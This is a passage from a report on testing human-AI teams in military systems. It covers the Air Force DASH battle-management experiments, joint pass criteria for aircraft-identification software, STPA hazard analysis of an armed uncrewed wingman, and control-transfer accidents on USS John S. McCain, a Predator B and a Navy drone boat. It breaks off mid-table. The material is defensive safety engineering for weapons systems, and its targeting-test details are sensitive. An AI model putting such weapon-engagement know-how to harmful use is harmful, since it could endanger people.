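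The human baseline in DASH 3 was also weak. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the scenarios deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the operators worked with unfamiliar, unclassified data instead of real data, and that one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had already reformatted all the briefing data for its software. The experiment therefore compared the best of several tools, using carefully prepared data, with people doing unfamiliar work. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

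Speed also has to be measured jointly, because the operator needs time to check the software's plans. The software produced ten plans in eight seconds, but an operator who takes two minutes to check each one needs 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write three plans. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, checking 6,000 solutions would take almost 17 hours. In practice an operator would look at a few and trust the software's ranking of the rest, so a joint test has to score the plans the operator chooses.

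Some of the DASH 2 plans were wrong. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) noted that such subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. They resemble algorithm A's errors more than B's.

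The published accounts do not mention anyone planting wrong advice to see whether operators would follow it, nor do they report how many of the software's own errors operators caught. In DASH 3, the organisers watched for invented or irrelevant output and saw none. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, operators in MASH had the job of stress-testing the AI's logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but someone asked to find faults is likely to notice more of them than someone busy with a battle.

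Air Force researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so they may know more than they have released. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026) quoted Ohlund as saying that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. The next sprint again compared baseline runs with runs using vendors' tools, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no scores.

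These were quick experiments with prototypes, and the Air Force did not present them as acceptance tests. An acceptance test based on one of them would need to score the final human decision, have operators do work they have trained for, and give them some wrong advice without warning.

### Objections to a joint pass mark

Programme managers have good reason to prefer a component score, because it is repeatable and a joint score depends on who is in the crew. In the breast-screening study, the best reader using the aid caught more than twice as many cancers as the worst. A company could therefore pass or fail because of the crew it drew.

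The remedy is to test more crews, choose them from ordinary units and report each crew's score. Performance would vary between crews in service anyway, and a buyer needs to know about that variation because a system that works only for the best crew is not ready to go to all of them.

Trial size is a harder problem. The teams with algorithms A and B differ by only 0.8 percentage points, so a trial would need about 10,000 tracks with each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if decisions by the same crew tend to be alike.

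Testers can reduce the number by measuring the rates separately. A component test measures the algorithm's accuracy, so testers need crews only to measure the fix rate and the spoil rate. About 30 errors from each algorithm would be enough to tell a fix rate of 20% from one of 60%. Telling a spoil rate of 1% from one of 2% takes more than 2,000 correct labels, but a unit could collect some of these during routine simulator training. Testers still have to scatter the errors among ordinary tracks.

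Skilled operators can also hide a weak algorithm. Suppose an algorithm labels only 85% of cases correctly, and an expert crew fixes 90% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct labels. The team scores 97.7%. With the same software, an ordinary crew that fixes 40% of the errors and wrongly changes the same 1% would score 90.2%. The expert crew might not sustain its score through a long night either.

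Testers can meet this objection by keeping component thresholds as entry conditions and using the joint threshold as the pass mark. Software that fails the entry condition never reaches the crews, which also saves money. Meeting it only qualifies the software for a joint trial. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise call for quality thresholds for the human, the AI and the two together. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) had already sorted measures into human, machine and team groups in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, though they found no agreed set of benchmarks.

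An entry condition that is too strict will exclude good teams. A programme that demanded 94% accuracy would reject algorithm B and buy A. The threshold should come from the joint pass mark. If the team has to score 95.5%, and operators can at best fix 60% of errors while spoiling 1% of correct labels, the algorithm needs an accuracy of about 91%. Both algorithms would then enter the trial, but only B's team would have a true score above the pass mark.

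Entry conditions can also cover how a company built the software. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for the Pentagon's developmental testers. Its items include whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the developers defined what happens outside the model's safe limits. The answers help testers decide where to look for problems. But a product could satisfy every item and still mislead its operators, so a high score should not count towards the joint pass mark.

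### A sample criterion

A programme buying software that labels aircraft for an air-defence crew could adopt something like the following. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | On recorded tracks the developer has not seen, the software labels at least 91% correctly and labels no more than 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile |
| Crews | Twelve ordinary crews with standard training work through matched scenarios with the new software and with the current system; six start with each |
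| Mission outcome | With the new software, crews stop at least 90% of simulated attacks, and at least as many as with the current system |
| Worst error | Crews fire on no friendly aircraft, in scenarios that include at least 60 friendly aircraft the software has labelled as hostile |
| Other errors | A hostile aircraft identified as friendly, or the reverse, counts as 10 points, and a late identification as 1; the total is lower than with the current system and no higher than for the software's unedited labels |
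| Weakest crew | No crew stops fewer than 75% of attacks |

If testers add extra software errors to the scenarios, they have to reweight the results for the "other errors" to match the error rate in the component test. Otherwise the software would look worse than it is, and the operators' corrections would look more valuable than they are.

Including 60 mislabelled aircraft makes the limit on the worst error much harder to meet than it would be with ordinary traffic alone. If crews fire on none of them, testers can be 95% confident that crews would fire on fewer than about 5% of such aircraft, provided the encounters are independent and realistic. The entry condition allows the software to mislabel 1% of friendly aircraft. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one wrongful shot from this cause in about 2,000 friendly encounters. That is still too high for a war with tens of thousands of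 friendly sorties, so testing for such a war would require more of these cases or a stricter entry condition. But the test would expose a crew that had learned to trust the labels. If crews fired on even one in ten of the mislabelled aircraft, they would have about a 0.2% chance of getting through all 60 without a wrongful shot.

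## Finding unsafe interactions before the trial: STPA for human-machine teams

A pass criterion can limit a danger that testers already know about, such as software that labels friendly aircraft as hostile. Testers also need to find dangers that nobody has listed, preferably before they book crews and simulators. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this on paper, using the control loops of STAMP, Leveson's accident model, to look for accidents that have not happened yet. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, sets out the method.

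In an invented example, a fighter pilot directs an armed uncrewed aircraft, the wingman. Its software tracks other aircraft and proposes targets. The pilot selects a track and sends "engage", which authorises an attack until the pilot cancels it. An operator at a ground station can send the same commands. Robertson, in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), used STPA on a similar wingman that the Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop. Robertson objected that earlier safety studies of such aircraft had calculated how likely a component was to fail, which is a different task from preventing a hazard.

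### Steps 1 and 2: losses, hazards and the control structure

The analyst first lists the losses that the programme wants to prevent. For the wingman they could be the death of friendly forces or civilians (L1), the loss of a friendly aircraft (L2) and the failure of the mission (L3). The next list contains the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses:

- H1: The wingman attacks a friendly or civilian aircraft (L1, L2).
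- H2: The wingman leaves a hostile aircraft free to attack (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: The wingman flies too close to another aircraft (L1, L2).

Reversing a hazard produces a safety constraint, such as "the wingman must not attack a friendly or civilian aircraft". The lists usually grow as the work goes on. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, by McCafferty and Bumgardner, covers the flight tests of a remotely piloted model airliner. They found two of their seven hazards only in later rounds. One was a failure to collect data, which qualified as a hazard because they had counted missing test data as a loss.

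In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. For a small system, a table can hold the same information. Its last column lists what each controller's process model must include.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What the controller has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | "Engage", "cancel" and route changes | Track list, proposed targets, weapon status | Which tracks are hostile, and what the wingman is doing |
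| Ground operator | The same commands | The same feedback, slightly later | The same, and what the pilot has already ordered |
| Wingman's software | Steering and weapon release | Sensor data, and orders over the data link | Which track the order refers to, whether the order still stands, and whose orders to obey |

Drawing this diagram for a real aircraft takes several attempts. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team started from the engineers' block diagram, and their first versions looked much like it. They thought a box called the "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller until the designers told them it was a network switch. The team also insisted that the flaps did not move during a roll, although the documentation described a command that moved them. The programmer then explained that the command was in the code but disabled. Such disagreements are useful to a tester because operators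 who learn the system from the same documents may form the same wrong picture.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst then takes each command and asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of answer. For the pilot's "engage" command, they could include the following:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not send "engage" when a hostile aircraft is about to fire on the formation | H2 |
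| Given | The pilot sends "engage" when the selected track is a friendly aircraft | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The pilot sends "engage" before selecting the new target, so the order applies to the previous track | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot cancels while the missile still needs guidance from the wingman | H2 |
| | The pilot leaves "engage" in force after the target turns out to be an airliner | H1 |

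Each entry names the controller, the command and the context, because the same command can be right in one context and fatal in another. The software needs its own table for the commands it gives, such as "release weapon". McCafferty and Bumgardner examined 33 commands this way and found 73 unsafe control actions.

They also removed any entry that depended on several failures or on another unsafe action happening first. This kept the list manageable and tied each remedy to one controller or command. But the Black Hawk shootdown happened only because many small problems coincided, so a tester who follows their rule should add these combinations back when writing scenarios.

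### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller might take an unsafe control action. The controller may have a bad decision rule, or a good rule but a wrong process model.

In the first scenario, the pilot's process model is wrong. Track 12 is hostile and track 15 is a friendly fighter nearby. The data link drops for 20 seconds, and when it returns the software has swapped the two numbers. The pilot's screen shows the new positions immediately but keeps the old labels for another ten seconds, so the friendly fighter appears as "12, hostile". The pilot sends "engage 12". The link, the software and the screen have all worked as specified, and the pilot has followed the procedure. This is plausible, since the crew of the Vincennes also had to cope with a change of track number.

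In the second scenario, the machine has the wrong process model. The pilot sends "engage", then learns that the target is an airliner and sends "cancel", but an enemy is jamming the link and the software never receives the message. It still records the attack as authorised, and its designers programmed it to finish an authorised attack if the link fails, so it fires. The pilot's screen shows "cancel sent", so the pilot believes the attack is over.

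The designers chose that rule because, if the wingman broke off whenever it lost the link, an enemy could stop every attack by jamming (hazard H2). As a compromise, the authorisation could expire after a few seconds without contact, and the pilot could see "cancel received" only when the wingman confirms it. The programme would then have to test whether the expiry time suits real attacks and whether pilots notice a missing confirmation.

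The analysis of the model airliner found a display problem of this type. An indicator showed that the automatic guidance was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so. An operator could hand over control, see the healthy signal and release the controls when neither the operator nor the guidance was controlling the aircraft. The team addressed this with a procedure in which the operator expects the guidance *not* to take over when switching from manual control.

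Most of that team's remedies were procedures, because the design was already final. Procedures need testing too, because a pilot under attack may skip a step.

### Why a search of one controller at a time can miss team problems

In standard STPA, the analyst considers the controllers' commands largely one at a time. This works poorly when two people can give the same command. If a target turns out to be friendly, the pilot's failure to cancel the attack is dangerous only if the ground operator also fails to cancel it, and vice versa.

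A careful analyst will write the other person's behaviour into the context, and standard STPA has found some joint failures this way. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example from an earlier study in which an operator approves plans for a fleet of drones. The fleet's software updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version and approves one too late. But the standard steps do not specify which combinations of controllers to examine, so finding such failures depends on which combinations the analyst thinks of.

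Kopeikin and colleagues therefore defined nine features of shared control, including shared authority over one process, transfer of authority, changes in team membership, and the need for controllers to keep their process models in agreement. They then looked for these features in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet fielded had more complex interactions than those in service. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that experience with today's aircraft will be a limited guide to the next ones.

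### STPA-Teaming: searching combinations of commands

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), an MIT doctoral thesis, turned these ideas into a method called STPA-Teaming. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of commands, and specifically for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. For "engage", they could look like this:

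| Problem | Combination | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Neither the pilot nor the ground operator sends "engage" | A hostile aircraft is closing in, and each thinks the other is dealing with it (H2) |
| Overlap | Both send "engage" | There are two hostile aircraft, both people choose the same one, and the wingman has no missile left for the other (H2) |
| Transfer | The pilot sends "engage" and then hands over control; the operator does not cancel | The target turns out to be friendly, and the operator does not know that an attack is under way (H1) |
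| Mismatch | Only the pilot sends "engage" | The wingman is currently obeying only the ground station (H2) |

One part of the search covers whether each controller gives each command. Two controllers and two commands make four yes-or-no choices, and so 16 combinations. The other part covers timing, such as whether one controller starts a command before another ends theirs. The transfer problem in the table is a timing problem because it depends on whether "engage" comes before or after the handover.

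The number of combinations grows very quickly:

Number of combinations = 2^(controllers × commands)

Three controllers with four commands each have 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations of commands given and not given, before the analyst considers timing or context. To handle so many combinations, Kopeikin's thesis uses an algorithm that relies on abstraction and automates part of the search.

Abstraction means leaving out details until they matter. In a simple version, the analyst first asks only whether anyone on the team sends each command, which reduces the 4,096 combinations to 16. "Nobody sends 'cancel'" is one case at either level of detail, but "somebody sends 'cancel'" stands for seven, because one, two or all three controllers might send it. The analyst lists those seven only if it matters who sends the command.

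The saving depends on the analyst judging correctly where the details matter. An analyst who assumed that the wingman obeys everyone equally would never split "somebody sends 'engage'" into separate cases by sender, and would miss the mismatch in the table.

Once the search has found an unsafe combination, the analyst looks for its causes. They first consider each controller's decisions and process model, then the nine features of shared control, and finally other causes such as faulty feedback. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already been through a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that were not in the earlier analysis.

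That is encouraging, but a second analysis of the same system often finds something new, whatever the method. A fairer comparison would have one group of analysts use standard STPA and another use STPA-Teaming, with the same amount of time and no access to earlier results.

### STPA-Coordination and the Norwegian drone course

Another extension starts from the conditions people and machines need in order to coordinate. Kip Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, argued that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on decision-makers who depend on one another. His method, STPA-Coordination, has the analyst check nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. To check predictability for the wingman, the analyst would ask whether the pilot knows what the aircraft will do when the link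 fails.

In *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to teams of humans and AI. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, then used it at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment on a five-day course for drone-swarm operators. The trainees had a day and a half of classes, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. They controlled up to three drones and took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries.

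The researchers studied two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The trainees followed the syllabus, and the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when they lost contact or ran low on battery, so component scores would have looked good. But trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. Frequent "new detection" alerts made them miss other cues. They were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a task would continue after an interruption.

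The researchers claim that STPA-Coordination achieved a completeness that less formal methods could not, but they did not try another method on the same sessions. They had seen coordination problems on the course before they applied STPA-Coordination, so the study shows that the method can organise known problems, not whether it would have predicted them. They warn that their simulator lacked real time pressure and emotional stress, which limits how well behaviour learned there carries over to live flying. A tester could use the three findings directly, for example by having two operators swap roles just as an urgent order arrives.

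### Turning a loss scenario into a test case

A loss scenario already contains most of a test case. The context comes from the unsafe control action, the trigger from the cause in the scenario, and the expected behaviour from the safety constraint. Testers then have to decide what to measure and when to stop. For the two wingman scenarios, the result could be:

| Part | Pilot has the wrong picture | Software has the wrong picture |
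|---|---|---|
| Context | A hostile and a friendly fighter are close together, and the wingman is ready to attack | The wingman is carrying out an attack that the pilot has authorised |
| Trigger | The link drops for 20 seconds; track numbers swap, and old labels stay on the screen for ten seconds | The pilot learns that the target is an airliner; the link fails just before the pilot sends "cancel" |
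| Expected behaviour | The pilot checks the identity again before sending "engage" | The authorisation expires and the wingman breaks off; the pilot notices that no confirmation has arrived and warns the ground operator |
| Measurement | Whether the pilot sends "engage" against the friendly fighter; time from the swap until the pilot correctly identifies it | Whether the wingman fires; time until the pilot realises that "cancel" has not arrived |
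| Stopping rule | Two minutes after a simulated shot, or five minutes after the swap if there is none | Two minutes after a simulated shot, or when the wingman has broken off and the pilot knows it, with a limit of five minutes |

The expected behaviour has to be specific enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. "The pilot maintains awareness" is too vague. Each run continues for two minutes after a shot to show whether the team notices its mistake. Live flights also need a rule that lets a safety officer stop the run at any time.

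Testers can check without a crew whether the software's authorisation expires, repeating the test thousands of times with different delays. Asim Abdulkhaleq developed a partly automated way to generate software test cases from STPA results. But only a joint test can show whether the pilot notices the missing confirmation.

A scenario can also lead to a design change instead of a trial. If engineers make the labels move with the aircraft, the first test case becomes a quick check that the change works, which frees the crew's time for something else. McCafferty and Bumgardner similarly separated design changes, training, checklist items and general procedures from functions that somebody had to verify, which they treated as possible test points.

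### Experience in flight test

US Air Force testers have worked with STPA for about a decade. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) argued that developmental testers were assessing safety the same way they assessed performance, by isolating components and measuring their reliability. Montes, then an Air Force major, applied STPA to a flight test project, compared the resulting safety plan with a traditional one, and surveyed test professionals about its usefulness. MIT's list of STPA research includes later work on small drones at Edwards Air Force Base and on an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

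Flight testers have found the first half of STPA much easier than the second. Wijayratne (2024) reported that identifying losses and hazards and modeling the control structure went smoothly, partly because these steps resembled what testers already did. When identifying unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, the group did not know where to start and struggled to agree. The work took so long that people lost interest, and they could not tell when they had finished.

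McCafferty and Bumgardner, who have US Air Force addresses, had a better experience. They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. They thought it was likely to identify more risks, and they valued the shared understanding it gave the team. But it could not establish whether the aircraft had the right batteries, which required ordinary engineering.

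### Too many scenarios and no probabilities

A large system produces more scenarios than anyone can test. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts took only the 110 with the highest priority through the final step, which produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. At the same rate, all 317 would have about 1,090 causal factors. Testing each factor once with each of twelve crews would take more than 13,000 runs.

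More automation can lengthen the list of unsafe control actions. In a 2016 study of automated parking, also on MIT's list, Thomas and Megan France found 50% more of these actions in designs with high levels of automation. Automation reduced the effect of some driver errors but introduced new ones, as well as machine errors. A longer list does not necessarily mean a more dangerous car, because STPA does not measure how often each action would occur.

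STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider them a source of false precision, and McCafferty and Bumgardner found that their discussions improved without them. Instead of saying that an operator would never do something, the team had to ask under what circumstances an operator might. In military systems, an enemy can also change the probabilities, for instance by jamming the link.

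But a programme with time for only 40 test cases has to rank the candidates. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a master's thesis by Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo, proposed a version of the Pentagon's risk matrix that replaces guesses about likelihood with a structured judgement of how well the available remedies work. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* recommends keeping the list short from the start, with a few broad scenarios that analysts refine only if they cannot find a solution at that level.

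It makes sense to begin joint tests with the worst hazards and to pick scenarios whose outcome depends on what the crew does. Measurements from trials are still needed to show that wrongful shots will be rarer than a set limit, because neither kind of ranking can show this.

### Dependence on the analyst

STPA gives analysts a structure, but they still have to think of the contexts and causes. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) advise teams to include an expert facilitator, typically someone who has spent years leading large STPA projects. They say success is limited without a qualified facilitator, training and practice. A small test team may find these hard to arrange.

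More formal procedures could reduce the problem. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a fixed structure for scenarios so that beginners do not get stuck and reviewers can see gaps. *FASR* (2026) presented a tool that identifies unsafe control actions automatically, and demonstrated it on an aircraft braking system. Like Rushby's model checker, the tool searches only the system that the analyst has described.

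The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* raises a related doubt about whether STPA can handle behaviour that emerges when independent systems work together. Leveson has rejected the idea that such "systems of systems" need different treatment, and used a complex defence system to show how to analyse one. Her answer works if the analyst can draw the whole control structure, which may be impossible in a coalition because each country may keep some of its procedures secret.

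### How STPA compares with other methods

The best comparison is a 2022 blind study by Jamal, Arif and colleagues, which MIT summarises in its list. Independent expert teams analysed a real industrial system, some with STPA and some with HAZOP, a standard method for finding hazards in process plants. The teams did not know that flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident. The STPA teams found hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP teams missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident.

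In 2021, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas and Van Houdt report a similar exercise for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which about 20 FAA experts and others from NASA and foreign and international aviation bodies analysed real systems. The participants compared their results with the standard analyses and with safety events that they had not known about, and found real flaws that the standard analyses had missed.

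Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice. That opinion is weaker evidence because they already knew what had gone wrong with the aircraft. The FAA findings came from participant surveys, and the exercise did not include a full certification project.

Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, is also an author of all three studies, so independent researchers should repeat them. None of the three compared STPA with another method designed for interactions. Adriaensen (2022) applied STAMP and two such methods to a robot that works beside people, and concluded that each could add something useful to traditional risk analysis.

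For AI, testers may want to supplement STPA with questions about the quality of the machine's output. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) draws the human's and the machine's decisions as two linked loops and checks at each link whether the output is accurate, stable and understandable in time. In its invented example, software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers but keeps changing it. The controllers may then ignore the software or follow it without understanding it. Analysts using standard STPA found a similar problem with the constantly changing drone plans.

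A programme can cheaply check for itself how well STPA predicts team failures. The analysts lock their list of scenarios before the trial, and afterwards someone who did not help write it counts how many of the team failures in the trial were on the list. The trial should include some ordinary missions that testers did not build from the scenarios. Otherwise, the analysts would get credit for predicting failures that their own scenarios had set up.

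## Testing transfers of control between crews and machines

Analysts can identify on paper when two people might both command a system, or when neither might, but they need a trial to measure what happens in the seconds when control moves.

In a sound transfer, exactly one party at a time has control authority, meaning the right and the technical ability to command the system. The party giving up control offers it, and the receiver accepts. The receiver's levers and switches match the system's current state before they take effect, and a display shows both parties who controls what. A transfer fails if nobody has control or two parties have it, if the wrong functions are handed over, or if the receiver takes over without knowing the situation.

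These failures are common enough that the US Navy collects them. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four scares at sea in which no steering hardware had failed. On one ship, the crew checked the rudders and left steering control at a station in the stern. The next day, when the bridge crew found that they could not steer, the sailor in the stern operated the switch to take control and unknowingly gave it back to the bridge. On another ship, the relief helmsman thought the autopilot was steering when it was off, and the ship drifted about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow. On a third, a mariner mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm and seized control from the stern while another ship was alongside.

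### USS John S. McCain: steering moved and nobody knew

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered the sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, published that November, show that steering also moved to the lee helm.

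The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to counter the current. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to turn left, and turning his wheel had no effect. He reported a loss of steering, and the bridge sent sailors to aft steering, the emergency station in the stern.

| Time | Event | Station that had steering |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm and the rudder centres | Lee helm |
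| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm |
| 05:22:07 | The port shaft slows, but the starboard shaft does not | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes control | Helm |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits the destroyer | Aft steering |

The two throttles on the USS John S McCain normally moved together, but transferring them to another station had unlinked them. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. For more than a minute, the starboard shaft kept driving the bow left, towards the tanker. Aft steering then made the turn worse, because its console was set to 33 degrees of left rudder when it took control. The collision killed ten sailors. The Navy faulted the sailor in aft steering for not checking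 the setting first. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, attributes the setting to a steering test the station had just done.

The crew had checked the rudders the afternoon before the accident and found that they worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that steering was available throughout the accident.

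The ship had five steering stations. In its backup manual mode, any of them could take control without permission from the station that had it. The computer-assisted modes required action at both stations. These modes were the official normal setting, but the commanding officer preferred backup manual because he thought it was more direct. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's summary of the NTSB's full report, reports that he said captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too. Investigators could not establish who had transferred steering control. The lee helmsman and his supervisor both said they had meant to transfer only the throttles.

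The bridge also had an emergency override button. According to the NTSB, pressing it would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The helmsman thought the button would send steering to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the emergency procedure's step of pressing it because she believed the ship was still in backup manual mode. Professional Mariner, citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the transfer had also switched the steering to computer-assisted mode.

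The NTSB put most of the blame on the Navy's training, procedures and oversight. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control, sailors could qualify without ever demonstrating a transfer, and the lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. But the NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the errors more likely. It recommended that helmsmen demonstrate transfers between all the bridge stations, which would show whether they can transfer control when ordered to. To find out whether they can recognise a transfer that nobody ordered, a tester has to move the steering to another station without warning them.

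### Nogales: a camera setting that stopped the engine

On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border at night. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house but hurt nobody. The aircraft's ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and the pilot could fly from either. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a lever whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

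| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console works the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera console. He did not use the checklist, which would have told him to move the camera console's lever forward to match his own. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* records that he said he was in a "hurry". The camera console's lever was in the middle, its usual position for camera work, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

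He saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The main display on the new console did not show engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. He could not easily tell whether this console had frozen too. He shut down the data link because he expected the aircraft to climb and fly a programmed route on its own. Without engine power, it descended until the hills blocked the signal. The NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had understood the problem quickly.

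Carrigan, Long and colleagues found in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that two backups had failed together. The aircraft shut off its satellite link to save battery power after the engine stopped, but the automatic restart could not work without that link. They also found that the pilot had done most of his flying on the older Predator A, where the levers did not have to match.

Both the Nogales pilot and the McCain's lee helmsman had learned on similar equipment with different controls. The Navy has more than 20 kinds of ship's control console, so it will often move people between them. Trial crews need to include some operators who have recently moved from the older system, with only the conversion training their service actually provides.

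The NTSB named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor who should have been in the ground station. Following the checklist would have saved the aircraft, but Carrigan and colleagues report 16 console lockups in the previous five months, or about 38 a year. If each lockup led to a switch, and pilots used the checklist 98% of the time, they would still skip it about three times every four years. A similar aircraft flown by the US Coast Guard had lost its engine in the same way in 2004, though its crew restarted the engine.

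### Channel Islands Harbor: the person in danger had no control

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. The Navy said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it.

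Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account. The drone's autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on this mode. In that mode, the drone had to keep 80 metres from every other object. That rule makes sense in open water, but the drone was tied to the towboat. It lurched forward, swerved from side to side across the towboat's path and overturned it, throwing the captain into the water.

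The drone then turned back towards him at speed, and another captain steered his own boat between them. A third boat pulled the man out of the water, about three minutes after the drone had first moved. He had the best view of what the drone was doing but no way to take control of it.

The cause is not fully settled. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a person with direct knowledge blamed both this accident and a later collision between two drone boats on a mixture of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. Manson's account is compatible with this. The operator's message removed a lock, but she writes that the autonomy mode had "somehow turned on", so a software fault may also have contributed.

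Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the drones display their mode prominently. Testers would still need to check that a towboat captain can stop the engine.

### Building a transfer matrix

The three accidents suggest that testers can choose cases by listing every controller (including the software), every function that can be transferred, and every mode in which a transfer might happen. Each direction of transfer is a separate case, because taking control from the software is a different task from giving it back.

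Number of transfers = controllers × (controllers − 1) × functions × modes

Suppose a drone boat has three possible controllers: an operator on shore, a towboat captain and its own software. Each can hand control of the engine or the steering to either of the other two, in two modes, under tow and released at sea. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 24 transfers. Each entry in the table covers both engine and steering, so the 12 entries cover all 24.

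| Transfer | Under tow | Released at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Shore operator to software | Must be impossible | Allowed |
| Shore operator to captain | Must work at once | Must be impossible |
| Captain to shore operator | Allowed | Allowed |
| Captain to software | Must be impossible | Must be impossible |
| Software to shore operator | Must work at once | Must work at once |
| Software to captain | Must work at once | Must be impossible |

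The transfers that "must be impossible" belong in the matrix because the accident at Channel Islands Harbor began with one of them. The matrix also shows which transfers a design is missing. In that accident, the captain had no way to take over from the software.

The number of cases grows quickly as designers add to the system. If testers run each transfer once under normal conditions and once under each of four kinds of difficulty, the totals are:

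| System | Controllers | Functions | Modes | Transfers | Runs per crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
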